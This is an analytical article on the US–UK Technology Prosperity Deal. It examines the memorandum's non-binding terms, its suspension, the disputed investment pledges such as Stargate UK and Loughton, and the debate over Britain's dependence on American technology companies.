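# Reception and criticism of the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal

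## What did the two governments sign, and does it bind them?

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding between the United States and the United Kingdom on artificial intelligence, civil nuclear energy and quantum technology. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what governments intend to do together, and it is usually not a treaty. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit.

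In the same week, US technology companies announced large UK investments, mostly in data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, names Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave among the investors and puts the total at £31 billion. One project, Stargate UK, was a data centre scheme from OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale. OpenAI paused it in April 2026.

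People use "the deal" to mean both the memorandum and the companies' pledges, but the two are separate. The companies did not sign the memorandum, and the governments promised none of the companies' money in it. The law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out the day after the signing, in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, that the pledges "do not form part of the deal itself". Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, wrongly wrote that the agreement itself "secured" the £31 billion.

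The memorandum sets out four areas of cooperation:

- On AI, the governments list joint research programmes, computing power for researchers, promotion of AI exports, and closer work between the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- On nuclear energy, they aim for reactor design reviews within two years, site licences within one, and independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.
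- On quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing and sensing, they plan a taskforce on benchmarking (agreed ways to measure how well the machines perform) and shared standards.
- A fourth heading, "Foundations for Frontier Innovation", takes in research security, 6G telecoms, the resilience of timing signals, and private investment in critical technologies.

The text uses "intend" throughout to describe the governments' plans to collaborate, and it lists what the focus areas "are expected to include". The White House used firmer language in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, announcing that the deal "commits the UK" to give up Russian nuclear fuel by 2028. In the text, that goal is one item in a list of expected focus areas, and it applies to both countries.

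### The terms of Part III

The two governments disclaim any legally binding obligation in the "Operation and Discontinuation" section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. They also state that "Nothing in this MOU commits the participants to the expenditure of funds." Their existing agreements stand, and any joint work must comply with each country's laws and international obligations. They can change the text by mutual written decision. Either can leave by written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the arrangement ends 180 days after the notice arrives. This notice period has little practical effect because the memorandum places no binding obligations on either government.

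The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the May 2025 trade arrangement under which the United States kept a 10% baseline tariff on most British goods but eased its tariffs on British cars and aerospace products. Like the memorandum, that deal is not legally binding. The memorandum does not define "substantive progress", specify who judges it, or provide for any notice that the memorandum has taken effect. In practice, either government can hold that the condition has not been met.

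The condition is also open to argument. Duncan Edwards, who heads the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the first part of the Economic Prosperity Deal, on tariffs and quotas, is clear, but the second part, on matters such as standards and economic security, "deals in big principles". Edwards said the US government read those principles as a promise of major change in how it trades with Britain, while the British government had red lines that the published framework did not set out.

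The timetable in Part IV depends on the same condition. The governments intend to convene a working group of ministers within six months of the date the memorandum becomes operative, and to hold a formal review within twelve months of that date and every year after. Several readers counted from the signature instead. The CBI, the main British employers' organisation, expected the working group by April 2026. Lentini and Adam (2025), in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis for BritishAmerican Business, expected it by mid-March, although a table in the same paper gives the correct wording. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the six months would run from the memorandum "becoming operative" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2025).

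Neither government appears to have said that the deal has become operative. Some work did begin. Lentini and Adam mention a funding call for US researchers working with British quantum centres, and implementation guides that the two governments had shared with each other but not published. The most likely explanation is that officials started cooperating because the deal had been signed, but that it never formally became operative.

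### An announcement or an agreement?

Some critics judged the deal by its legal form. *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, compares the text with an ordinary commercial deal. Where a commercial deal would set out payment, the text states that it commits no funds, and where one would set out delivery, it has a plan to convene a working group. The piece likens the result to "vapourware", the industry's word for a product that is announced but never ships. It argues that politicians like memoranda because they can make a large announcement without the hard parts, procurement and delivery, and that big companies like them because a visible tie to government deters competitors and costs them nothing.

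Hogan Lovells read the law the same way. The firm wrote that the memorandum is "relatively light on detail" and commits neither government to change its laws, policies or trade rules, or to provide specific funding. But it saw some use in the governments' "convening power", their ability to bring businesses on both sides together and encourage investment. It also asked who would control the resulting infrastructure. That is a question of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run, control and regulate its digital systems without another state's or company's consent.

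The text itself says it has no legal force, and nobody disputes this. The dispute is over whether it can still have an effect, and BritishAmerican Business made the fullest case that it can. Lentini and Adam count 27 commitments: eight on AI, eight on nuclear energy, seven on quantum and four under the last heading. They call the non-binding form "not unusual in diplomatic contexts" and put most weight on the working group and the yearly review, which they describe as "tangible mechanisms for sustained cooperation and accountability".

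They also concede that the commitments have no clear timelines or measurable targets, that much of the language is aspirational, and that a good part of the content is not new. The two countries' main science funding agencies already had a memorandum from 2023, their AI institutes had one from April 2024, and their nuclear regulators have cooperated since 1975. Their case is weakest on the mechanisms they value most, because the governments tied these to an operative date that either government can postpone.

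Other business groups were more positive but asked for the same missing details. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed access to American scale and computing power in *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), published on the day of signing, but noted that the projects, funding and leadership had not yet been settled. The CBI called the announcements "a vote of confidence" in the UK and said firms would want to see them delivered.

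### Why Parliament had no vote

Three days before the signing, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, demanded a binding vote in Parliament to prevent what he called a "Silicon Valley stitch up". In the Liberal Democrats' *Ed Davey calls for vote in Parliament on US-UK tech deal* (2025), he said the deal must not weaken online protections for children, which rest on the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes platforms protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. He also said it must not cut the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces.

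Parliament did not vote on the memorandum, and no rule required it to. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a government that wants to ratify a treaty must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can resolve against ratification. The Commons can do so again if ministers persist. But the Act covers only agreements that bind states under international law. The two governments disclaimed any legal obligation in the memorandum, so ministers had nothing to ratify. Even a treaty would not have given Davey what he asked for, because the procedure starts after signature and does not oblige the government to hold a vote.

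The published text mentioned neither the tax nor online safety, so its wording did not support Davey's fear. But the link to the Economic Prosperity Deal gave Washington a way to raise both subjects later, and a vote on the memorandum's text would have done little to prevent that.

### The suspension of December 2025

The United States used the link within three months by suspending the deal, though reports differ on the date. Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025) says British officials confirmed on Monday 15 December that the United States had suspended the deal the week before. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, publicly confirmed the suspension on Tuesday 16 December. Fattahi gives 16 December in one place and the week of 8–15 December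 in another. The accounts are consistent if the United States made the decision in the week of 8 December and announced it on the 16th.

IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* quotes Kratsios as hoping, "in line with Section III" of the memorandum, to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments". As TechInformed noted, this refers to the clause on the operative date. Kratsios changed the condition slightly, because the clause refers to progress in general, which would include American progress, and he asked for progress only from Britain. Part III provides for leaving the memorandum but not for pausing it. Since the commitments are not binding, though, Washington needed no such provision and could stop work without giving the written notice that leaving requires.

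The stated grievance was Britain's reluctance to loosen rules on food and industrial goods, and the tax and the Online Safety Act were background issues. Starmer's spokesman played the matter down, saying that "negotiations of this kind are never straightforward" and that the two sides remained in "active conversations", according to Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*. Peter Kyle, then business and trade secretary, had been in the US for talks that month, and TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* reported that more would follow in January.

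In Parliament, ministers avoided saying that the deal was suspended. When an MP asked in January whether it was, Narayan replied only that the government looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

The Business and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises trade policy, learned more on 10 February 2026. Edwards told it that ministerial cooperation had stopped until the United States saw the progress it wanted on the Economic Prosperity Deal, though civil nuclear work was progressing. One member, Dan Aldridge, complained of "a lot of noise and very little substance". Edwards answered that all such agreements are frameworks and that the detail was meant to come from the follow-on talks, which the United States had suspended.

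Jonathan Legh-Smith of UKQuantum, the quantum industry's association, told the Business and Trade Committee that day that "there was no deal as such". He described it as a list of actions, which the industry had hoped for because it gave people a mandate to carry them out. He said the pause had removed that mandate. The two countries' national measurement laboratories work together on benchmarking and standards, and he said that staff had instructions "not to engage". His evidence partly undercuts the vapourware argument, because suspending a mere announcement would not have stopped any work.

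Two companies, however, said their investment pledges did not depend on the deal. Microsoft's Hugh Milward said its investment "continues irrespective" of the deal, and Ben Richardson of CoreWeave said much the same. CoreWeave had just committed to a data centre in a Scottish AI Growth Zone, an area where the government eases planning and grid connections for such sites.

### From the restart of talks to late 2026

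The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted, according to Kirkwood. MPs struggled to establish what had restarted when they questioned the trade minister, Chris Bryant, on 9 March. Aldridge asked him whether the deal was operational. Bryant told the Business and Trade Committee that it was "a series of chunks", some progressing and some paused, and gave quantum research as an example of progress. The chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the committee had heard that quantum benchmarking had stalled. Bryant then cited a joint venture in nuclear fusion instead. When asked directly whether the deal was suspended, he said only that "work is ongoing on chunks of it".

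Aldridge also asked whether the package was just rebranded business between companies. Bryant said that parts of it "would not have happened" without cooperation between the governments. His official Kate Joseph added that much of the deal consists of helping companies work together, and that much of this work was continuing. The ministerial working group had not met, and neither could say when it would.

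Bryant was more explicit in a letter of 8 May, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade relating to further information* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the United States had paused the deal at the end of 2025 and that the two sides had reopened the civil nuclear part in January. He said the working group would meet "when cooperation on the deal is resumed in full". On 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), Narayan answered another question about the group, mentioning "ministerial-level discussions" but giving no date. The deal was still partly on hold when, on the same day, Kyle proposed a technology partnership with the European Union along the same lines, as Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*.

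Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. His government has signalled that it may reconsider the Digital Services Tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026), but it has not secured the memorandum's full return. The two countries have continued to cooperate through other channels. In September they prepared agreements on fusion, AI and computing, announced in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Later that month the two defence ministries formed a partnership on military AI, described in Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Fusion and secure AI infrastructure are both on the memorandum's list, so these other agreements may deliver some of what it promised.

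In late October Kirkwood said the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table", partly revived but with its future uncertain. By early December 2026 neither government appeared to have announced a full resumption, an operative date or a first meeting of the working group.

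## How much of the promised investment was real?

The American suspension of the deal in December 2025 cancelled none of the companies' pledges, but it was still uncertain whether the companies would spend the money, and on what. The total pledged is also hard to establish, because politicians and commentators gave at least six different figures for the same week of announcements.

### Six totals for one week

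In a press release of 16 September 2025, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, the UK government put the technology companies' combined commitment at £31 billion. The next day, in *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit*, it announced £150 billion from US companies in all sectors. After the signing, Starmer spoke of "£250 billion flowing both ways across the Atlantic" in *PM's remarks at State Visit press conference* (2025). Trump claimed $350 billion in deals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S.–UK Tech Pact Spurs $350B in Cross-Atlantic Deals* (2025). Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale*, an analysis of the deal's costs, gives a figure of $200 billion for British AI alone.

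| Total | Who gave it | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| £31 billion | UK government, 16 September | Technology pledges, mostly for data centres | From two years (Google) to about five (Salesforce) |
| £150 billion | UK government, 17 September | US companies' pledges in all sectors, including technology | Up to ten years |
| $200 billion | Just Security | Apparently the £150 billion in dollars | As above |
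| £250 billion | Starmer, 18 September | Investment in both directions | Not stated |
| £280 billion | UK government, notes of 17 September | Investment in both directions, plus UK government purchases from US companies | Five years for the purchases |
| $350 billion | Trump, 18 September | Deals "across many sectors" | Not stated |

Just Security's figure of $200 billion for AI is almost certainly a mistake. Reuters' *US state visit yields record 150 billion of investment UK says* (2025) converts the £150 billion total for all sectors to $204.87 billion, and Just Security seems to have taken this as the total for AI. That makes the technology pledges look almost five times as large as they were. The law firm Reed Smith made a similar mistake when it described the £150 billion as a boost for "AI, data, and digital infrastructure".

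Of the £150 billion, £100 billion is a ten-year pledge from the investment firm Blackstone, which had already announced £10 billion of it for data centres. The government called its total new, but Reuters reported that officials had combined new pledges with previously announced ones. Blackstone aims to invest in "assets", which would include buying existing British buildings and companies. Prologis, which owns warehouses and business parks, gave £3.9 billion as the value it hopes its developments will reach, not what they will cost.

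The £280 billion includes about £60 billion that the British state plans to spend with US companies over five years. The state already spends around £10 billion a year with them, so £50 billion of the £60 billion would continue spending at the present rate. Without these purchases, the total is £220 billion, which also differs from Starmer's figure of £250 billion, for which he gave no breakdown.

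### What is in the £31 billion

The £31 billion figure is the only total that describes the technology pledges, but it at first appears too small, because Microsoft's £22 billion, Nvidia's £11 billion and Google's £5 billion add up to £38 billion. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists all three under a total of "over £30 billion". *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments* (Nolan, 2025) treats £31 billion as the size of the deal itself.

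The government's list explains the gap. It gives no price for Nvidia's part, and the items that do have a price come to about £31.4 billion:

| Company | Pledge | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | 2025 to 2028 | Data centres and equipment; running costs |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years | Capital spending, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
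| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Not stated | Data centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | To 2030 | Its UK business, including new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Not stated | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Not stated | Data centres |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Two years | Expansion of its London headquarters |

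Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company's pledge made up more than two-thirds of the technology investment announced that week, according to The Verge's *Microsoft trumps Google with $30 billion investment in the UK*. His remark supports the reading that the total excludes Nvidia's £11 billion, because Microsoft's share is about 70% without that money and only a little over half with it.

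Officials had good reason to leave out Nvidia's £11 billion. Nvidia (2025) described the money as "up to £11 billion" from itself and its partners, including Nscale and CoreWeave, while ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster* attributes the total to the partners. Nvidia's named projects include a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, which is also in Microsoft's pledge, and a Scottish data centre, which is also in CoreWeave's. Adding the £11 billion would therefore count some of the same equipment twice. The government also left out renewed commitments from Oracle and Amazon, mentioned further down its release. The charge of double counting therefore mostly fails against the £31 billion, although it is fair against people who add up the companies' own headline figures.

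The criticism that not all the money was new is better supported. Microsoft said it would spend $30 billion from 2025 to 2028, with half going to capital spending and half to its existing operations in Britain, including a workforce of 6,000. It would presumably have paid most of those people anyway, and part of the four-year period had passed before the announcement. Without Microsoft's running costs, the £31 billion falls to about £20 billion. The sum for new buildings and equipment is lower still, because Google, CoreWeave and Salesforce also included research or operating costs in their pledges. Google's pledge covers a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire that was ready to open that week, so much of the building work must have been done before the deal.

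The government also credited the £31 billion to "American tech firms", but AI Pathfinder describes itself as a British company. Without its £1 billion, the listed pledges total just under £31 billion.

### Imported chips and British jobs

Much of the money pledged for data centres buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run AI models. ITPro counts chip orders as part of Nvidia's £11 billion. Nvidia announced 120,000 GPUs, so the £11 billion comes to about £92,000 per GPU, including the buildings and equipment around it.

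A company that installs chips in Britain can report their full price as investment in Britain, even if it rents the space they stand in. Nvidia's advanced chips are made abroad, mainly in Taiwan. For example, a company that imports £900 million of chips and pays British builders and electricians £100 million to house them could announce a £1 billion investment. Only the £100 million would add to Britain's GDP at the time of purchase, because the chips raise investment and imports by the same amount, and the two cancel out in the national accounts. Later the country gains rent, wages for a fairly small permanent staff, some tax, and whatever its businesses and researchers achieve with the computing power.

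Ministers' main argument was that British firms would get the chips "they need to adopt AI, innovate and compete", which is more about how companies will use data centres than about building them. Hogan Lovells also expected the investments to bring new facilities, jobs and skills. The ministers' argument is reasonable, but it depends on the chips going into operation, and the size of a pledge is a poor guide to its value for Britain.

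The job figures make the same point. The government said the £150 billion would create more than 7,600 jobs. It did not show the sum, but the new jobs with numbers attached in its list come to exactly 7,600:

- 3,000 at the engineering company Amentum
- 2,500 at a planned nuclear plant in Hartlepool
- 1,000 at Bank of America in Belfast
- 600 at BlackRock's Edinburgh office
- 350 at the data analysis company Palantir, for defence work
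- 150 at Boeing in Birmingham

None of these jobs comes from the AI data centres, which were by far the largest part of the technology pledges.

For AI, ministers said a new AI Growth Zone in the North East could create more than 5,000 jobs, and projected that Google's spending would create 8,250 jobs a year at British businesses. The day after the £150 billion announcement, Starmer raised the overall jobs figure to more than 15,000, again without a breakdown. These are forecasts, and the Google figure appears to describe work its spending would support at other firms.

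### "Phantom investments"

The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) summarises the Guardian's March 2026 checks on some of the government's AI investment claims. Guardian reporter Aisha Down went to Loughton, where Nscale had said its supercomputer would be running by the end of 2026, and found a working scaffolding yard and no sign of construction. Nscale had said it had bought the site, but land records still showed another company as the owner. The government had also announced a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, but the Guardian found that nobody had signed one.

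The Guardian called totals based on companies' own reports "phantom investments". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

Some of this evidence concerns promises made before the deal. The £14 billion of private commitments that the Guardian criticised dates from January 2025, when the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan and Nscale announced its Loughton project. The state visit added Microsoft as a customer at Loughton. The land records are weaker evidence than the scaffolding, because registration can lag behind a purchase. But the ministry's admission still matters for the deal, because ministers put together the £31 billion from company announcements of the same kind. If they were not checking whether the companies followed through, the total reflects only what companies said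 in one week of September 2025.

### Stargate UK

The weakest promise of that week was Stargate UK, and others described it in firmer terms than OpenAI had. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it would consider renting them from Nscale. The number might later grow to 31,000, at several sites including Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. The government announced a "major deal" to "deliver a Stargate UK". Nvidia wrote that its chips would be operating in Nscale's data centres by 2026. By July 2026, The Next Web was writing that the project had "promised" the 8,000 chips.

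OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. It blamed the cost of energy and British regulation, and said it would go ahead when these "enable long-term infrastructure investment". The complaint about energy has substance, as The Next Web reports that industrial power costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden. It is less clear which regulations OpenAI meant. The Next Web reports that the company pointed to unsettled rules on AI and copyright, but TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* says that it gave no specifics, and offers copyright only as a possible explanation.

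Events in Norway suggest that British conditions were not the only cause. OpenAI had also been in talks with Nscale about a data centre at Narvik, where power is much cheaper. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not reach an agreement there either, and that Microsoft took 30,000 chips at the site instead. High British electricity prices cannot explain why a Norwegian deal failed. OpenAI may have been cutting back its plans more widely, or it may have disliked Nscale's terms, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

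Critics of the government's economic policy mostly accepted OpenAI's account of the pause. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* quotes one who told the Guardian that it was "a stark warning" and that "Britain is becoming too expensive to build in". This criticism assumes that Stargate UK was a real investment that Britain lost. The Guardian's later reporting raised the possibility that there had been little investment to lose. In July 2026 it reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site for the project before announcing it. The Next Web adds that nobody had applied for planning permission or begun to build at Cobalt Park.

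The £31 billion that TechRadar's headline attributes to Stargate UK was the total for all the technology pledges. The government never put a price on Stargate UK, so pausing it did not reduce that total. Anyone following only the £31 billion figure would not have noticed that one of the best-known projects had stopped.

### Microsoft leaves Loughton

Loughton was a firmer plan than Stargate UK, with a named customer and more than 23,000 GPUs on order or planned, but it was still delayed. By April 2026 the opening had slipped from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027, according to National Technology News. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reports that Nscale obtained planning permission but then learned that its 90-megawatt grid connection would not arrive in time. In July, Pratty (2026) wrote in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*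 that Nscale was talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian company, about supplying power. By late September the wait looked likely to last into the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

Microsoft then withdrew, leaving the site without its only publicly announced customer (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center*, 2026). The Telegraph first reported the withdrawal in October, while Nscale was preparing to raise $3 billion by listing its shares (Dina, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*, 2026). Microsoft confirmed it on 19 October (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026).

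Both companies played down Microsoft's withdrawal. Microsoft said its decision concerned one site and it was still committed to working with Nscale. Nscale said it would carry on and look for other sources of energy (Williams 2026, *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*). Microsoft's statement is believable because it was already taking large amounts of computing capacity from Nscale in Norway and Portugal. That also makes the grid delay the most likely reason for its withdrawal, though EconoTimes found no stated reason in the first reports.

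### The pledges in late 2026

Leaving Loughton does not cancel Microsoft's £22 billion pledge, which also covers its other data centres and running costs. In September 2025 Smith had promised "British pounds, not empty tech promises", and said the company would be "good for every cent". Microsoft may still spend the full amount by the end of 2028. But the Loughton supercomputer was the only new project Microsoft named when it made the pledge, and the government had used it as a showpiece.

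Google's two-year pledge, which runs until September 2027, has the clearest physical result, the Waltham Cross data centre. CoreWeave was still committed to its Scottish site in February 2026. There appears to be no official count of the money spent under these or the smaller pledges.

Nscale is still building in Britain, but on a smaller scale. With Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, it is installing up to 14 megawatts of computing capacity at three existing BT sites, The Next Web reported in July. It had planned 50 megawatts at Loughton, with room to grow to 90. It has also put €695 million into a project in Portugal to supply 66,000 newer Nvidia chips to a Microsoft campus.

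Nvidia's promise is in the most trouble. The company said its partners would build and operate the new British data centres, with up to 120,000 GPUs in all, by the end of 2026, and Nscale was to install up to 60,000 of them. Stargate UK might have taken 31,000 and Loughton about 24,000, but neither project had an active customer by early December 2026.

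## Does the deal make Britain more dependent on American technology companies?

If the companies keep their pledges, Britain will gain computing power, and American companies will own most of it or supply its chips. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, attacked the deal for this reason during the state visit, saying Britain risked becoming "a kind of vassal state, technologically", according to The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?*. UKTN's *Nick Clegg slams recent US-UK tech trade deals* reports that he also called the deals "one-sided" and warned that turning to Silicon Valley instead of homegrown companies would leave Britain "defanged".

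Other writers argued that investment could make Britain more dependent on American technology companies because those companies own the equipment and the AI models, the US government can give them orders, and British customers cannot easily switch suppliers. They said British ministers then have to worry about American retaliation when they tax or regulate.

### From ownership to leverage

Researchers at RUSI asked how sovereign the new infrastructure could be if American companies fund, design, build and operate it. Britain relied on those companies long before the deal. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft hold almost 80% of the British cloud market, according to Computer Weekly. The economist Maria Savona counted 348 data centre sites operating in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). Ten groups held about three-fifths of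 the capacity, which Savona described as almost entirely in the hands of "a small number of global players".

The pledges would add to this dependence. Even Nscale, the British company involved in several of the projects, buys its chips from Nvidia, which has also backed it financially. Its main customers at Loughton and Stargate UK were to be American.

British technology companies also tend to come under American ownership. RUSI cites DeepMind, which Google bought for £400 million in 2014, and the quantum company Oxford Ionics, which its American competitor IonQ bought in 2025. Clegg conceded that British companies go to Silicon Valley because they cannot raise enough money to grow at home. Rejecting the deal would not have solved this shortage of funding.

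Ownership matters because American companies must obey US law wherever their equipment is. In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, a post for Cambridge's Bennett School, Turobov (2025) notes that US export controls, sanctions rules and cloud companies' terms of use allow suppliers to end a foreign customer's access when US foreign policy requires it. Turobov warns that Washington could use them as a "kill switch", leaving the affected governments with no recourse.

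US authorities can also seek data under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that companies under US jurisdiction hold anywhere in the world. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes a warning about this from Civo, a British cloud company. Civo has a commercial interest in the warning because it competes with the American providers, but the law does give US authorities this power.

In *Starmer's tech deal is a national security gamble*, Bego gives an example of a government using such power. In March 2025 the Trump administration used Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, as a negotiating tactic. RUSI cites Musk's boast that he could collapse Ukraine's front line by disconnecting its army. British customers could face the same two risks: an order from Washington or a decision by a company's owner.

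They could escape both by changing supplier, but this is often hard. Once a hospital or ministry has built its systems on one company's platform, it is expensive to move the data and rewrite the software, so the next contract tends to go to the same company. Turobov writes that a government in this position has only "rented access". Just Security raised the same concern about the deal.

In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found dependence on American technology companies across the public sector, naming Palantir, Microsoft and AWS as suppliers on which the state depends. They wrote that the government appeared "worryingly comfortable with this". In *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the committee urged ministers to use a 2027 break clause to leave Palantir's NHS data contract. A break clause and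 time to build a replacement make a customer much less dependent on its supplier.

Bego, a researcher at the foreign policy institute Chatham House, argued that Trump had already used this kind of dependence as leverage in the tariff talks of summer 2025, when Europe's reliance on American technology forced it to weaken its technology rules. The suspension of the deal that December partly supports her argument, because the US government withheld technology cooperation to press Britain on trade. But it did not interfere with any commercial service in Britain.

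### What "sovereign" means when the owner is American

Ministers presented the deal as a way to gain sovereign capability by putting the best American equipment on British soil. Whether it does that depends on what counts as sovereign. *Tech sovereignty*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, uses a strict definition, infrastructure "entirely operated, located and governed within one jurisdiction", which excludes an American-run data centre in Essex. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said sovereign capability meant "ensuring the UK has what it needs" to lead in AI, according to an MP who quoted her in a March 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). This definition is much looser and covers almost any investment, including one that increases dependence.

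Turobov offers a more useful definition, based on who controls the technology rather than where it comes from. A government has control if it can inspect the algorithms its public services use, decide where sensitive data is kept, change supplier, and help set technical standards. techUK, which had welcomed the deal, also argued for a definition based on control rather than the supplier's nationality, according to MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026).

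By that measure, having the hardware in Britain helps with some risks more than others:

- **Chips:** If Washington banned exports, chips already in Britain would keep working, but their owners could not replace or add to them. Britain would have some time to adjust.
- **Data centres:** British regulators and courts have power over a building in Britain. But an American operator also has to obey Washington, and the two sets of orders could conflict.
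- **Models:** Customers usually reach the most advanced models over the internet, on terms that the developer sets. The developer can cut them off at once, and a British data centre full of chips would not restore the model.

The deal's investments were mostly in chips and buildings, so they did least about the risk that could arrive fastest.

### The case for relying on allies

Supporters deny that American strength has to come at Britain's expense. In ITIF's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal Demonstrates Digital Solidarity, Says Center for Data Innovation* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, said leadership among allies "is not a zero-sum contest". Britain would get infrastructure and better public services, and the United States would get a strong research partner and a wider market. This is a fair answer to the charge that only America gains,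 but Bhatti did not address the concern that one country could end the arrangement with much less harm to itself than the other.

A more sceptical reply is that Britain has no independence to lose. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week, wrote that AI sovereignty "borders on meaningless" when so many businesses already rely on American cloud companies. She put the American share of the world's AI supercomputers at about 75% and Britain's share of world computing capacity at 3%, a gap that no British budget could close.

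Most of the deal's critics accept this but disagree with Olson about what a country with 3% should do. Just Security called the deal an "unnecessary and premature capitulation", arguing that Britain's researchers and start-ups gave it a stronger bargaining position than ministers thought. Davies (2025), in *The UK’s £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, a Guardian article, suggested that Britain follow slightly behind the leaders, using older models that cost far less to buy and run. That would reduce the need for American investment, but Britain would have to do without the newest systems.

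Clegg's position became more complicated in 2026, after he joined Nscale's board. In City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, he called the sovereignty debate "slightly dishonest", arguing that nobody sensible would train a large language model in Britain because energy was too expensive and copyright law put developers off. But in the same interview he said Britain had "an astonishing level of over-reliance on American tech".

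These remarks are consistent with his 2025 criticism. He still thinks Britain depends too much on American companies, but he doubts that it can build its own leading models. He proposes running open models, which anyone can download, on computers in Britain with no link to an American server. He noted that the best of them are Chinese and said he would not be "particularly squeamish" about using them. This would deal with the risk of a model being withdrawn. It would also benefit Nscale, which sells the computing power to run such models, so Clegg now has a financial interest in the solution he recommends.

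### What happened when Washington restricted access

In June 2026 some users lost access to American AI models. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, which in effect barred people who were not US citizens from using them, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The loss of access lasted 18 days, according to Information Matters. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to about twenty approved partners at the administration's request. The US Commerce Department cleared the models for general release after twelve days.

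The Anthropic case is much better evidence for the critics than the GPT-5.6 delay, because Washington restricted access by nationality and did not exempt allies. Most American companies had to wait for GPT-5.6 too. Both interruptions were short and neither targeted Britain in particular, but British customers had no say in when access stopped or resumed.

The government had argued that Britain could have sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology, as long as it had leverage over its partners. In a July report on science diplomacy, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee doubted that leverage would be enough. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said Britain needed a realistic plan or risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* points out that the data centre programme's computing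 capacity does not guarantee access to models. Researchers who briefed Parliament that week reached a similar view in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

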